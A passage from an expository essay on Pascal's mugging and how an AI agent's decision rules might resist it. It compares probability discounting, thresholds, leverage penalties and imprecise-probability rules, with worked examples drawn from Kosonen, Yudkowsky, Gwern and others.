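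An agent that ignores improbable possibilities has to decide what counts as one possibility. Rethink Priorities gives the example of someone deciding whether to wear a seatbelt on a drive with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. That chance is the sum of the chances of an accident in the first inch, the second inch and so on. If the drive is five miles long, the average chance per inch is about 3 × 10^-11. An agent with a threshold of 10^-9 would wear a seatbelt if it treated the accident as one possibility, but not if it considered each inch separately.

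To solve this, Kosonen suggests grouping outcomes by utility, so that equally good or bad outcomes count as one. All equally bad accidents are then counted together, wherever they happen. But this grouping can help a mugger. If there are a thousand separate ways in which paying might bring exactly 10^15 units, each with a probability of 10^-12, their combined probability reaches the threshold and the agent pays.

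Grouping by utility fails when every outcome has a slightly different value. Beckstead and Thomas consider a prize of x years of happy life, where x is a random real number between 0 and 1. Each exact value of x has probability zero, so an agent that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore them all, however low its threshold. A designer could sort utilities into bands, but would then have to choose how wide to make them. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable states inevitably makes decisions depend on how the agent divides up the world.

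### What should the agent cut?

Kosonen compares five versions of probability discounting. All of them can make the agent refuse the example offer, but each goes wrong elsewhere.

**Naive discounting** removes every outcome with a probability below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 10^-9 is given a ticket with a 10^-12 chance of winning 10^15 units. The agent doesn't care whether it keeps the ticket or throws it away. This indifference violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world and better in some.

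**Lexical discounting** uses the improbable outcomes to break ties, so the agent keeps the ticket. But this helps only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. Kosonen's counterexample uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Option | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Y | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

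Y pays $100 instead of X's $10 in state 2, and the two pay the same in every other state. But the total probability of $100 is below 3% for both options, so the agent ignores that prize and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. X is then worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and Y is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5. The agent chooses X because it gives a higher chance of $10, even though Y is at least as good in every state and better in state 2.

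**State discounting** ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. It drops states 2 and 3 for both options, which leaves a tie, and the tie-breaker favours Y. The difficulty is how to divide the world into states. Suppose the agent does this separately for each pair of options, merging states whenever the difference between them doesn't affect either option. Kosonen then considers three bets on a random number from 1 to 100, with a threshold of 2%:

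- A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count. A is worth $20, so the agent prefers it to B. When it compares B with C, the number 1 is a separate state, so the agent ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When it compares A with C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because C pays differently on each. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to nothing. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

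If the agent divides the states once for all three bets, it chooses B. But if C is then withdrawn, it switches to A, although it was never going to choose C. The agent could instead compare each bet separately with doing nothing, but then it would again choose X over Y.

**Stochastic discounting** applies the threshold to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The agent starts with the smallest gain, weighted by the probability of gaining at least that much. It then adds each further increase, weighted by the probability of gaining at least the new total, and stops when this probability falls below the threshold. It treats losses the same way. X and Y both come to 0.51 × $10 = $5.10, and the tie-breaker correctly favours Y.

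**Tail discounting**, which Beckstead and Thomas formulate, orders the outcomes from worst to best and cuts off probability equal to the threshold at each end. It also favours Y. Stochastic and tail discounting both avoid the seatbelt problem because they use cumulative probabilities, so splitting an outcome into less probable outcomes of equal value makes no difference.

But tail discounting can fail to stop a mugging if the agent has some other chance of a vast payoff. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting 10^16 units from an unrelated source, whatever it does. The top billionth of its possible outcomes then consists almost entirely of that larger payoff. The mugger's 10^15 units are no longer in the part the agent cuts off, so the agent counts them in full and pays. Stochastic discounting has the same problem if it is applied to the agent's final level of utility.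 Applying it only to gains and losses relative to the status quo avoids this, but Kosonen notes that the agent must then sometimes prefer an option with a lower chance of reaching some level of utility and no higher chance of reaching any other.

Both versions also violate independence, because mixing gambles can push a probability below the threshold. Suppose an agent that uses stochastic discounting has a 2% threshold. It would rather have nothing than an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Now suppose it has a 98% chance of winning $1 and faces that choice only in the other 2% of cases. The overall chance of losing $1 million is then 1%, which the agent ignores, so it prefers a plan that includes the gamble. This makes it vulnerable to a money pump.

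Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either still favours tiny chances of enormous payoffs in some cases or produces cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

### Dominance or continuity

An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can violate the continuity axiom. Suppose the threshold is 10^-9. The agent prefers a chance of exactly 10^-9 of winning 10^15 units to a certain 5 units. But if there is any risk that it won't get that chance, the overall probability of winning falls below 10^-9 and the agent prefers the 5 units. If the agent also ignores probabilities exactly at the threshold, it satisfies this form of continuity, but Kosonen shows that it violates a closely related one.

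Another of Kosonen's arguments applies wherever the designer sets the threshold. Suppose option D gives a 1/2 chance of 100 units, a 10^-12 chance of 10^15 units and otherwise nothing. Option E is the same except that its largest prize is one unit smaller. With a threshold of 10^-9, the agent ignores the largest prize in both, so D and E come out equally good in its calculation. If it is therefore indifferent between them, it violates statewise dominance.

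The agent could use the largest prizes to break the tie and choose D. But adding a 10^-30 risk of getting nothing instead of D slightly lowers the chance of 100 units, which the agent does count, so D becomes worse than E. The same happens however small the added risk is. Continuity requires D to remain better than E when the risk is small enough, so the agent violates continuity instead.

Any agent that ignores improbable outcomes must therefore violate one principle or the other. State discounting may escape this argument, but it still leads to cycles or dominated choices. Monton plays down the dominance violations because expected utility theory is also indifferent between options that differ only in a state with probability zero. Violating continuity is probably the better choice for a designer, because the money pump against it doesn't guarantee a loss. Even so, it is odd for an agent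 to ignore a 10^-12 chance of a vast prize and then choose between two options on the basis of a 10^-30 risk.

### Small risks that add up

A probability that is negligible for one decision may not be negligible across many. Rethink Priorities describes an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless a missile deflects it. A billion people could each fire one, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of success. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is about 63%. But if each person ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. A billion copies of an AI system with the same threshold would make the same mistake.

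Kosonen gives a similar example in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit someone. The shot seems better for every individual, yet it is worse overall. Probability discounting therefore violates ex ante Pareto.

One solution is for agents to consider their decisions together and ignore small probabilities only if their combined probability is also below the threshold. This would save the Earth from the asteroid without making everyone pay the mugger. The missiles succeed or fail independently, so their chances add up. But the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so a million payments are hardly more likely to produce a reward than one. Kosonen notes the drawback that an agent's correct choice then depends on the choices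 facing other agents, even distant agents it cannot affect.

### Where should the threshold be?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, describes someone who accepts one offer a second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion offers in a lifetime. If each has a 10^-21 chance of success, the person will almost certainly never win. A reader proposes ignoring any bet so unlikely to succeed that someone who took such bets all their life would expect to win less than once. For 1.9 billion bets, the threshold is about 5 × 10^-10, so the agent would refuse offers with a 10^-21 chance.

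An AI could make far more decisions than a person. A million copies that each made a thousand decisions a second for 60 years would have a threshold of about 5 × 10^-19, and they would all pay the mugger. Another reader objects that combining a lifetime of bets only creates one large bet with a small chance of success, which doesn't solve the original problem.

Rethink Priorities bases the threshold on the limits of evidence. An agent can calculate the exact chance that a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row. But the probability that a mugger is honest reflects ignorance about what the world is like, and the evidence is rarely good enough to distinguish one tiny probability from another. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 in 900 million, the agent may treat the probability as zero. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, though someone still has to decide how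 poor the evidence must be before the agent may do this.

According to the post, the argument is weakest when the chance of a missile hitting the asteroid is uncertain. It suggests that the agent may then use a probability from the higher end of the range, because wasting a missile is much less bad than failing to stop the asteroid. A mugger could use the same reasoning, because the agent loses 10^15 units by refusing an honest mugger and only 5 by paying a liar. At a probability of 1 in 900 million, the promise has an expected value of about 1.1 million units.

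Rethink Priorities sees a stronger case for rounding small probabilities down to zero when there are many remote possibilities on both sides. An agent that cannot tell which are more likely may reasonably ignore them all. Hiller and Hansen's opposing muggers are one example, unless hearing a mugger's promise gives the agent a reason to favour paying.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith adds a non-probabilistic notion of risk to decision theory and uses it to explain which risks an agent may ignore.

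### Can the chance of the agent's own failure set the threshold?

*Bounding the Long Tail*, an engineering preprint by Razdan, proposes a threshold specifically for AI agents. The agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning or perception, such as a hardware fault, corrupted software or a successful deception. Engineers could estimate the probability of such a failure from component failure rates and past errors. Razdan suggests it might be 10^-10 or less for a well-designed system, in which case the agent refuses the example offer.

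One awkward consequence is that more reliable agents are easier to mug. If the agent's probability of failure were below 10^-12, it would pay the mugger. Razdan also suggests that a group of independent agents could use a lower threshold, because a majority is unlikely to fail at once. With three agents that each have a 10^-10 chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^-20, so the group would pay a mugger whom each member would refuse on its own.

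Razdan's main claim is that no evidence can raise a hypothesis back above the threshold, because the agent's own failure will always be a better explanation. To test this, suppose the mugger performs an apparent miracle. Let the miracle be certain if his powers are real, equally certain if the agent's reasoning has failed, and almost impossible otherwise. The agent started with a probability of 10^-12 for real powers and 10^-10 for failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of real powers after the miracle is about

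10^-12 / (10^-12 + 10^-10) = 1/101

Razdan is right that failure remains the better explanation, since it is still 100 times more likely than real powers. But the probability of real powers has risen to almost 1%, about 100 million times the threshold. The agent now expects nearly 10 trillion units from the promise, so it pays.

The agent could raise its threshold to the new probability of failure, about 99%, but it would then ignore almost everything it might need to consider, as well as the mugger. If a malfunction were less likely than real powers to produce this particular miracle, the probability of real powers would rise even further.

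The claim does hold for some hypotheses. If failure explains the evidence as well as real powers do, the probability of real powers can never reach the original threshold if it starts below roughly 10^-20, the square of the probability of failure. In the example offer, the probability of real powers starts 100 million times higher than that.

A more ordinary explanation protects the agent better. Suppose the agent had given a 2% probability to the mugger being a skilled conjuror who could produce the same effect. The probability of real powers could then never exceed about 10^-12 / 0.02 = 5 × 10^-11, which is below the threshold of 10^-10. The agent would refuse unless the mugger did something a conjuror could not.

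## What if large promises are believed less in proportion to their size?

A leverage penalty lowers the agent's probability for a promise at least in proportion to the promise's size. If the mugger adds three zeros to his offer, the agent considers it at least a thousand times less probable, so the larger number gains him nothing. The penalty changes only the agent's beliefs, so the agent still maximises expected utility, and its utility can be unbounded.

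### Why a simplicity prior is not enough

Solomonoff induction already penalises complicated stories, because each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its starting probability. The agent breaks even on the example offer at a probability of 5 × 10^-15. It would therefore refuse if the shortest program for the mugger's story were at least 48 bits long, as the program for a story about beings who simulate our universe surely is.

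In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's mugger, who offered 10^18 days of life, chose a number too small to cause the problem. He accepts that a simplicity prior can deal with promises of this size, since about 332 bits of complexity would offset even a promise to save 10^100 lives.

The prior fails against both a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol) and 3↑↑↑↑3 because each number is vast but has a short description. The penalty therefore has to depend directly on size.

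### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a penalty in reply to Yudkowsky's original post. If one person's choice decides what happens to N others, only one of those people is the chooser. Your chance of being the chooser should therefore be about 1/N before any evidence about who you are.

*Pascal's Muggle* extends the argument to shared responsibility. Suppose that at most 10 people can be responsible for any one event, and that at most 10 events can decide how a person's life goes. Each life then depends on the choices of at most 100 people. If each chooser helps decide the fate of X people, there can be at most 100 choosers for every X people, so a randomly selected person has at most a 100/X chance of being a chooser.

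### The expected gain stops growing

Write V for the size of the promise, and suppose that the agent's prior probability that the mugger will keep it is k/V. The constant k reflects everything except size, such as how likely it is that anyone has these powers. The expected gain is

(k/V) × V = k

for every V. If k is 1 and the cost is 5 units, the agent expects to lose 4 units and refuses, whatever the mugger promises. The three extra zeros that won over the more sceptical agent in the example offer now lower its probability from 10^-15 to 10^-18, and the expected gain stays at 1.

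The penalty doesn't determine k. An agent that believes the example offer with probability 10^-12 has a k of 1,000, so it would give up 5 units for a promise of any size.

A mugger can also lower his price. Yudkowsky imagines someone who expects to save one life by paying $5. This person instead offers a penny if the mugger will save one five-hundredth as many people. The smaller promise is 500 times more probable, so the expected gain is still one life, now for a penny. Similarly, an agent with k = 1 would refuse to give 5 units for 10^15 but would accept the same deal in six equal instalments, because it would expect to gain 1 unit from each and lose only five-sixths of a unit. To avoid this, it would have to treat the six promises as a single claim about their total.

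A similar problem arises when the agent considers every possible size at once. Each size adds k to the expected gain, and there are infinitely many sizes, so the sum is infinite. To solve this, Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior. If a world's shortest program has K bits and the agent's choice affects V people in it, its probability is about (2^-K)/V. Multiplying by V leaves 2^-K, and in the standard version of Solomonoff's scheme these terms add up to no more than 1. De Blanc's proof that expected utilities fail to converge does not apply here, because it depends on utilities growing faster than probabilities shrink, and this prior lowers the probability in proportion to the utility.

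### Weak evidence is enough to make the agent pay

Suppose the agent now sees something that is r times as likely if the mugger is honest as it is if he is lying. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is honest are multiplied by r. As long as rk is much smaller than V, his probability rises to about rk/V, and the expected gain becomes

(rk/V) × V = rk

The size of the promise cancels out again, so with k = 1 the agent pays as soon as r is above 5:

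| Strength of evidence (r) | Probability of 10^15 units | Probability of 10^100 units | Expected gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-15 | 10^-100 | 1 | refuses |
| 4 | 4 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^-100 | 4 | refuses |
| 10 | 10^-14 | 10^-99 | 10 | pays |
| 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-91 | 10^9 | pays |

With evidence of ten to one, the agent hands over 5 units even though it puts the odds against the man's promise at 100 trillion to one. A competent conjuror could produce stronger evidence than ten to one. In the earlier test of Razdan's threshold, a 2% chance that the mugger was a conjuror was enough to make the agent refuse. Here the same 2% only limits r to about 50, so an agent with k = 1 would give up almost 50 units.

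A smaller k offers more protection. If k is one in a million, the mugger needs evidence stronger than 5 million to one to get 5 units. The same evidence is enough even if he promises 3↑↑↑↑3 units, and an honest stranger with a modest offer has to meet the same standard.

Yudkowsky describes a mugger who tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim judges that this evidence favours the mugger's claim by at least a billion to one, so he expects to save at least a billion lives. He pays the five dollars, though he still believes the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious, but less stupid than ignoring the sky. At least the victim's response is proportional to the evidence, and it would be the same if the mugger had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people instead of 3↑↑↑3.

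### Steeper penalties

The essayist Gwern, in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, compares priors that fall more slowly than the reward grows, equally fast, and faster. The table gives an example of each, with a cost of 5 units:

| Prior | Expected gain from 10^15 units | Evidence needed for 10^15 units | Evidence needed for 10^30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√V | 3.2 × 10^7 | none | none |
| 1/V | 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
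| 1/V² | 10^-15 | 5 × 10^15 to 1 | 5 × 10^30 to 1 |

The first prior doesn't stop the mugging, because the mugger can always raise his offer. The third stops it firmly, because the evidence required grows with the size of the promise.

Gwern objects that a mugger can exploit the third prior by splitting an offer into instalments. Suppose the mugger splits the example offer into 100 million parts, each promising 10^7 units in exchange for 5 × 10^-8 of a unit. With the prior 1/V², each part has a probability of 10^-14 and an expected gain of 10^-7, twice the amount the agent gives up. The agent therefore accepts every part and loses the full 5 units.

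According to Gwern, a linear prior has no such weakness, because an agent that refuses the whole offer will also refuse each part. This fails if k is fixed, as in the example of the six instalments, but holds if the prior also depends on the price, so that the probability is m × c/V for some constant m. The expected gain is then mc, and the agent pays if m is above 1, however the mugger divides the offer. Gwern seems to mean this version, since the agent in the essay refuses every mugging with a constant of 0.9 and accepts every one with a constant of 1.1. But such an agent finds a mugger less credible when he asks for less money for the same promise, which needs justification.

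Gwern adds that the agent can learn the constant. The agent lowers it each time a mugger fails to deliver and eventually stops paying, which limits its total losses. This works for a mugger who promises money tomorrow, but not for one who promises to save lives in another universe, because the agent never finds out whether he did. The agent also remains easy to persuade, since with the constant at 0.9, evidence favouring the mugger's claim by 1.2 to 1 would make it pay again.

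The essay also tries to derive the linear prior from complexity. A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in our mathematical notation but a long one in others, and Gwern suggests that the average length of its description over all languages might equal the number itself. But translating between any two general-purpose programming languages adds only a fixed length to a program, so a number with a short description in one has a fairly short description in the other. Also, if the average description of V were V bits long, the prior would be 2^-V, which falls far faster than 1/V.

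### Yudkowsky's Muggle

A steep penalty can make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter. In his story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The Muggle refuses because his prior probability of being able to help that many people is one in a googolplex. He still refuses after the stranger opens a burning hole in the sky. He would need about a googol bits of evidence to change his mind, more than his senses could ever receive. He would always think it more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the experience.

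A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects them too, because they would give everyone alive today an impossibly large influence. If the equations were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, provided present-day humans don't destroy themselves first.

Unlike the Muggle, an agent with the linear prior 1/V would pay once the sky opened, because the stakes would make up for the low probability, and it would try to protect the googolplex of future people. But it would still believe that the stranger was lying and that its colleague's theory, or at least what the theory implies about the future, was false. An agent with the prior 1/V² would disbelieve the same claims and would not act on them.

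Yudkowsky says he would react to the hole in the sky by questioning his prior. If a claim deserved a probability of 10^-100, he would almost never see evidence for it as strong as 10 billion to one, so seeing such evidence suggests the prior was a mistake. He compares this to someone who gives a theorem a 50% probability, then raises it to 91% on seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious. The axioms have not changed, but the person had not worked out what followed from them.

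The mugger in the dialogue answers that if a hole in the sky would convince Yudkowsky, he must already give the claim some probability that evidence could raise to a reasonable level. The strongest evidence a human could receive in a century would favour a claim by at most about 10^(10^26) to 1, so his prior must be at least 10^(-10^26), and 3↑↑↑3 lives are more than enough to outweigh so small a probability. Yudkowsky replies that he will revise his prior only if he sees the evidence, not if he merely imagines it. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power.

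This is a sensible policy for a person, but it is hard to program. Yudkowsky calls the procedure underspecified and the whole problem "wide-open". The agent needs a rule for when to abandon its prior and what to replace it with. If the new prior has no leverage penalty, a sufficiently impressive mugger can turn the agent back into one that pays for any large enough promise.

### What counts towards the size of a promise?

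Hanson's argument counts people whose fate depends on someone else's choice. It covers threats as well as promises, since only one person in N could doom the rest by refusing. It does not obviously cover the offer in Bostrom's dialogue, where the mugger promises extra days of life to Pascal himself. One could count days instead of people, so that only one day in 10^18 is the day Pascal decides about the wallet. But this requires Pascal to reason as if today could have been any other day of his life.

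The argument is even less convincing for an AI that wants paperclips. Paperclips make no decisions, so an AI that could create 10^15 of them would not be in a rare position among decision-makers. *Pascal's Muggle* suggests counting every node in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person. A random node has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others. This extends the penalty to paperclips only if the AI reasons as if it could have been a paperclip. If it counts only decision-makers, it may be the only one, and the penalty disappears.

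Exact copies of the agent also complicate the count. If there are 3↑↑↑3 copies and they all make the same choice, no copy is in an unusual position. Gwern raises a similar objection about an infinite universe, in which everyone could affect X people. Mennen's LessWrong post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* reports a reply from readers that if there are that many copies, ordinary liars are much more likely to be approaching them. When one copy pays, they all do, so the total cost also grows with the number of copies.

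The penalty may also make an agent too sceptical about real opportunities. Gwern gives the example of global warming, which could affect trillions of future people. An agent with a 1/V prior would initially give humanity less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing anything about it. A computation penalty, which Yudkowsky considered in his original post, has a similar defect, because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

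Yudkowsky answers that ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty of this size. Suppose the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and all of it depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^-68. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that improbability, and the eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. He argues that looking around a room is enough, because hardly anyone in those 10^80 centuries would see such a room.

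This shows that someone in a universe with such a future can discover that they are an early human, but not that the future will be so large. If humanity dies out soon, early humans affect relatively few people, so that hypothesis largely escapes the penalty, and it predicts exactly the same view of the room. The penalty therefore still favours an empty future by an enormous factor. Yudkowsky says he worries that his proposal may have strange implications for problems like this, about an observer's place among all observers.

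### Is this a belief or a patch?

A common objection to the penalty is that it changes beliefs to correct a fault in decisions. Defenders of unbounded utility say that the utility function is not open to revision, and critics of the penalty can say the same of probabilities with more force. Designers may reasonably adjust a utility function because it describes what the agent wants, but probabilities are supposed to describe the world, and a belief is no less likely to be true because acting on it would require large sacrifices.

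Hanson's argument partly answers this objection. If subjects are sure that their king will give his throne to one of his 10 million subjects, ordinary probability still implies that each should put their own chance at one in 10 million. But this reasoning only works when the large number is a number of people who could have been the chooser, so it does not justify a penalty on paperclips or on days of Pascal's life.

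*Pascal's Muggle* suggests that the combined penalty would be true in a certain kind of multiverse. Every program there is real to a degree that depends on its simplicity, and its share of reality is divided among everything inside it. Yudkowsky calls this share "magical reality fluid" to make clear how confused he is about it.

Other defenders adopt the penalty without deriving it from anything. Critics call such a prior dogmatic, since it assigns high confidence to the mugger being wrong before he has said anything. In some versions, infinite stakes get a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Defenders compare the prior with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Nobody can prove that the world is simple, but people have to assume something like it to learn from experience, and they may have to assume a leverage penalty to make decisions. The comparison is fair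 up to a point, but the need to make decisions does not determine which prior to assume, since a prior of 1/V² also stops the mugger, and so does one that makes an exception for a particular religion.

Another defence bases the prior on experience. Most actions have small effects, so the agent might assume that the value of an action follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The probability of an action being worth 10^15 units is then about 10^(-2 × 10^29). Even Yudkowsky's upper limit for a century of evidence, 10^(10^26) to 1, could not overcome this, so the agent would be a Muggle about the example offer itself. If the logarithm of the value follows the bell curve instead, the probability is about 10^-261. Evidence could overcome that, but it is still far lower than 1/V, and we can learn very little from everyday experience about actions so far outside it.

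### Opposite muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and argue against relying on a penalty. Their Pascal says that the probability of receiving x days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

This is close to a leverage penalty with k equal to one-millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth his wallet. He also assumes that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x, which makes the expected gain from the whole deal tiny.

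The mugger then introduces his Boss. If he promises x days, 2^x others will silently promise the same. The number of promises now cancels the 1/2^x, so each possible x contributes x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) of a day. That is about a billionth of a day when x is 1, but it rises towards a millionth as x grows, so the sum over all x is infinite. Pascal puts the chance that this story is true at one in 10^18, but an infinite sum divided by 10^18 is still infinite. He could make the sum finite again by replacing x with 2^x in his formula, but the mugger complains that Pascal is inventing a new prior for every story.

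This complaint has less force against Hanson's version. Pascal's mistake was to apply the penalty to each promise separately. If it applies to the total effect of his choice, the Boss has raised that total from x to x × 2^x, and the probability should fall accordingly. Each x then contributes at most k/2^x, and these contributions sum to no more than k.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. A stranger points out that one of the Boss's companions might give Pascal the same reward precisely because he refused. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention only to the remote possibilities that favour paying. Once Pascal sees that equally likely and equally valuable possibilities favour refusing, he can ignore both sets without ignoring small probabilities in general. He should still count the small harm from driving a car, for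 example, because no matching benefit cancels it.

*Pascal's Muggle* rejects this kind of cancellation because the mugger's words would be slightly better evidence for one possibility than for the other, and with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference would determine the choice. Yudkowsky concludes that the prior still has to be about 1/(3↑↑↑3) or lower.

Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's words may instead be evidence against his claim. Someone with power over the laws of nature would have little reason to want Pascal's wallet, so people who ask for wallets are less likely than others to have such power.

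The two defences work better together. Suppose paying and refusing each have a prior probability of k/V of bringing the prize, worth V, and the evidence multiplies these probabilities by r and s respectively. The expected gain from paying instead of refusing is then (r − s)k. With k = 1, the agent gives up 5 units only if r exceeds s by more than 5, however large the promise is. Without the penalty, the difference between r and s needed to justify paying shrinks as the promise grows. If a being with real powers is also a hundred times less likely than a liar to ask for the 5 units, r starts at 0.01, and the mugger needs further evidence of more than 500 to 1.

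## When does an agent with a set of probabilities refuse?

An agent with a leverage penalty must still assign one probability to the mugger's promise, whereas an agent with imprecise credences can have a range. Its credal set is a set of probability functions, which can assign different probabilities to the same claim. The smallest and largest of these are the claim's lower and upper probabilities. Whether the agent refuses the mugger depends on the range for the promise and on the agent's decision rule.

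### Why use a set of probabilities?

The main argument for credal sets is that evidence is sometimes too thin to support a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. An agent knows that the first is fair and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. It knows nothing about the second coin's bias and has no reason to favour either side, so with a single probability function it would probably settle on 1/2 again. A credal set can represent the difference by giving heads exactly 1/2 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

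Symmetry at least suggests a number for the second coin. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing suggests a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste. It is just as hard to assign a precise probability to a mugger's claim to have magical powers. The agent accepts the example offer at a probability of 10^-12 and refuses it at 10^-15, and a credal set can include both probabilities.

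Credal sets can also explain some common choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite, so no single probability function supports both. A credal set in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 can represent a preference for known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest instead that people suspect anyone who offers a bet of having some advantage over them. It is sensible to suspect a mugger, but if suspicion only lowers the agent's probability by a fixed factor, the mugger can compensate by promising more.

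Some machine-learning researchers already use credal sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an agent that draws a ball from an urn may know only that the probability of red lies between two limits. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds the set from data, keeping the models whose likelihood is high enough relative to that of the best-fitting model. A parameter α controls how strict this test is. At α = 1 only the best-fitting predictions remain, and as α approaches 0 the set grows to include every possible probability, so the designer must choose how imprecise the agent is.

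### Rules for choosing

Write EU_p(a) for the expected utility of act a under probability function p. Four rules are common:

- Gamma-maximin: choose the act whose worst expected utility, min EU_p(a) across the set, is highest.
- The Hurwicz rule: choose the act with the highest value of h × min EU_p(a) + (1 − h) × max EU_p(a), where h is a weight between 0 and 1 on the worst case.
- Maximality: any act a is permissible unless some other act b has EU_p(b) > EU_p(a) for every p in the set.
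- E-admissibility: act a is permissible if at least one p in the set has EU_p(a) ≥ EU_p(b) for every other act b.

If the set has only one member, all four rules reduce to maximising expected utility. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how they can come apart when it has more. The example is a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. Four of the bets on offer are:

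| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Gamma-maximin selects D, the sure gain. E-admissibility rules out D because, whatever the probability of heads, one of the other bets has an expected gain of at least 2.40. Maximality permits all four, since no single bet beats D at every probability in the range. The Hurwicz rule selects C when the best and worst cases have equal weight.

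Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds Gamma-maximin far too pessimistic as a requirement of rationality. Maximality can permit an act, like D, that is best under no function in the set. As Elga pointed out, it can also let an agent turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain. E-admissibility can let an agent turn down both bets too, and it rules out the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. Mogensen claims only that no rival is clearly better than maximality, not that maximality is correct.

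### The example offer with a range of probabilities

Suppose the agent's probabilities that the promise in the example offer will be kept range from 0 to 10^-12. Refusing has an expected value of 0 whichever probability is used. Paying has an expected value of −5 at a probability of 0 and 995 at 10^-12.

An agent that follows Gamma-maximin refuses because the lowest expected utility is −5 for paying and 0 for refusing. It would also refuse a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 units if the lower probability were still 0.

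Maximality and E-admissibility permit both paying and refusing, because paying is better under some probability functions and worse under others. Neiva notes in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* that these two rules always agree when there are only two options. An agent that follows either rule still needs a way to choose between permissible acts. If it chooses at random, a mugger who keeps returning will collect 5 units on about half his visits.

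Under the Hurwicz rule, where h is the weight on the worst case, paying is worth 995 − 1,000h, so the agent pays unless h is at least 0.995. An agent with h = 0.99 still hands over the 5 units. If the mugger promises 1,000 times as much, h has to be at least 0.999995 for the agent to refuse. For any fixed h below 1, a large enough promise makes the agent pay. When h is 1, the Hurwicz rule is the same as Gamma-maximin.

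Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, discusses another rule, which minimises the most expected utility the agent could lose by choosing the wrong option. Refusing could lose 995 units and paying could lose 5, so an agent with this rule also pays.

### How low must the lower probability be?

If the lower probability is 10^-14 instead of 0, the worst expected value of paying is 10^-14 × 10^15 − 5 = 5 units. Paying is then better than refusing under every function in the set, so an agent with any of these rules pays.

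For a Gamma-maximin agent to refuse every promise G at a cost of c, its lower probability has to satisfy

lower probability of G × G ≤ c, for every G.

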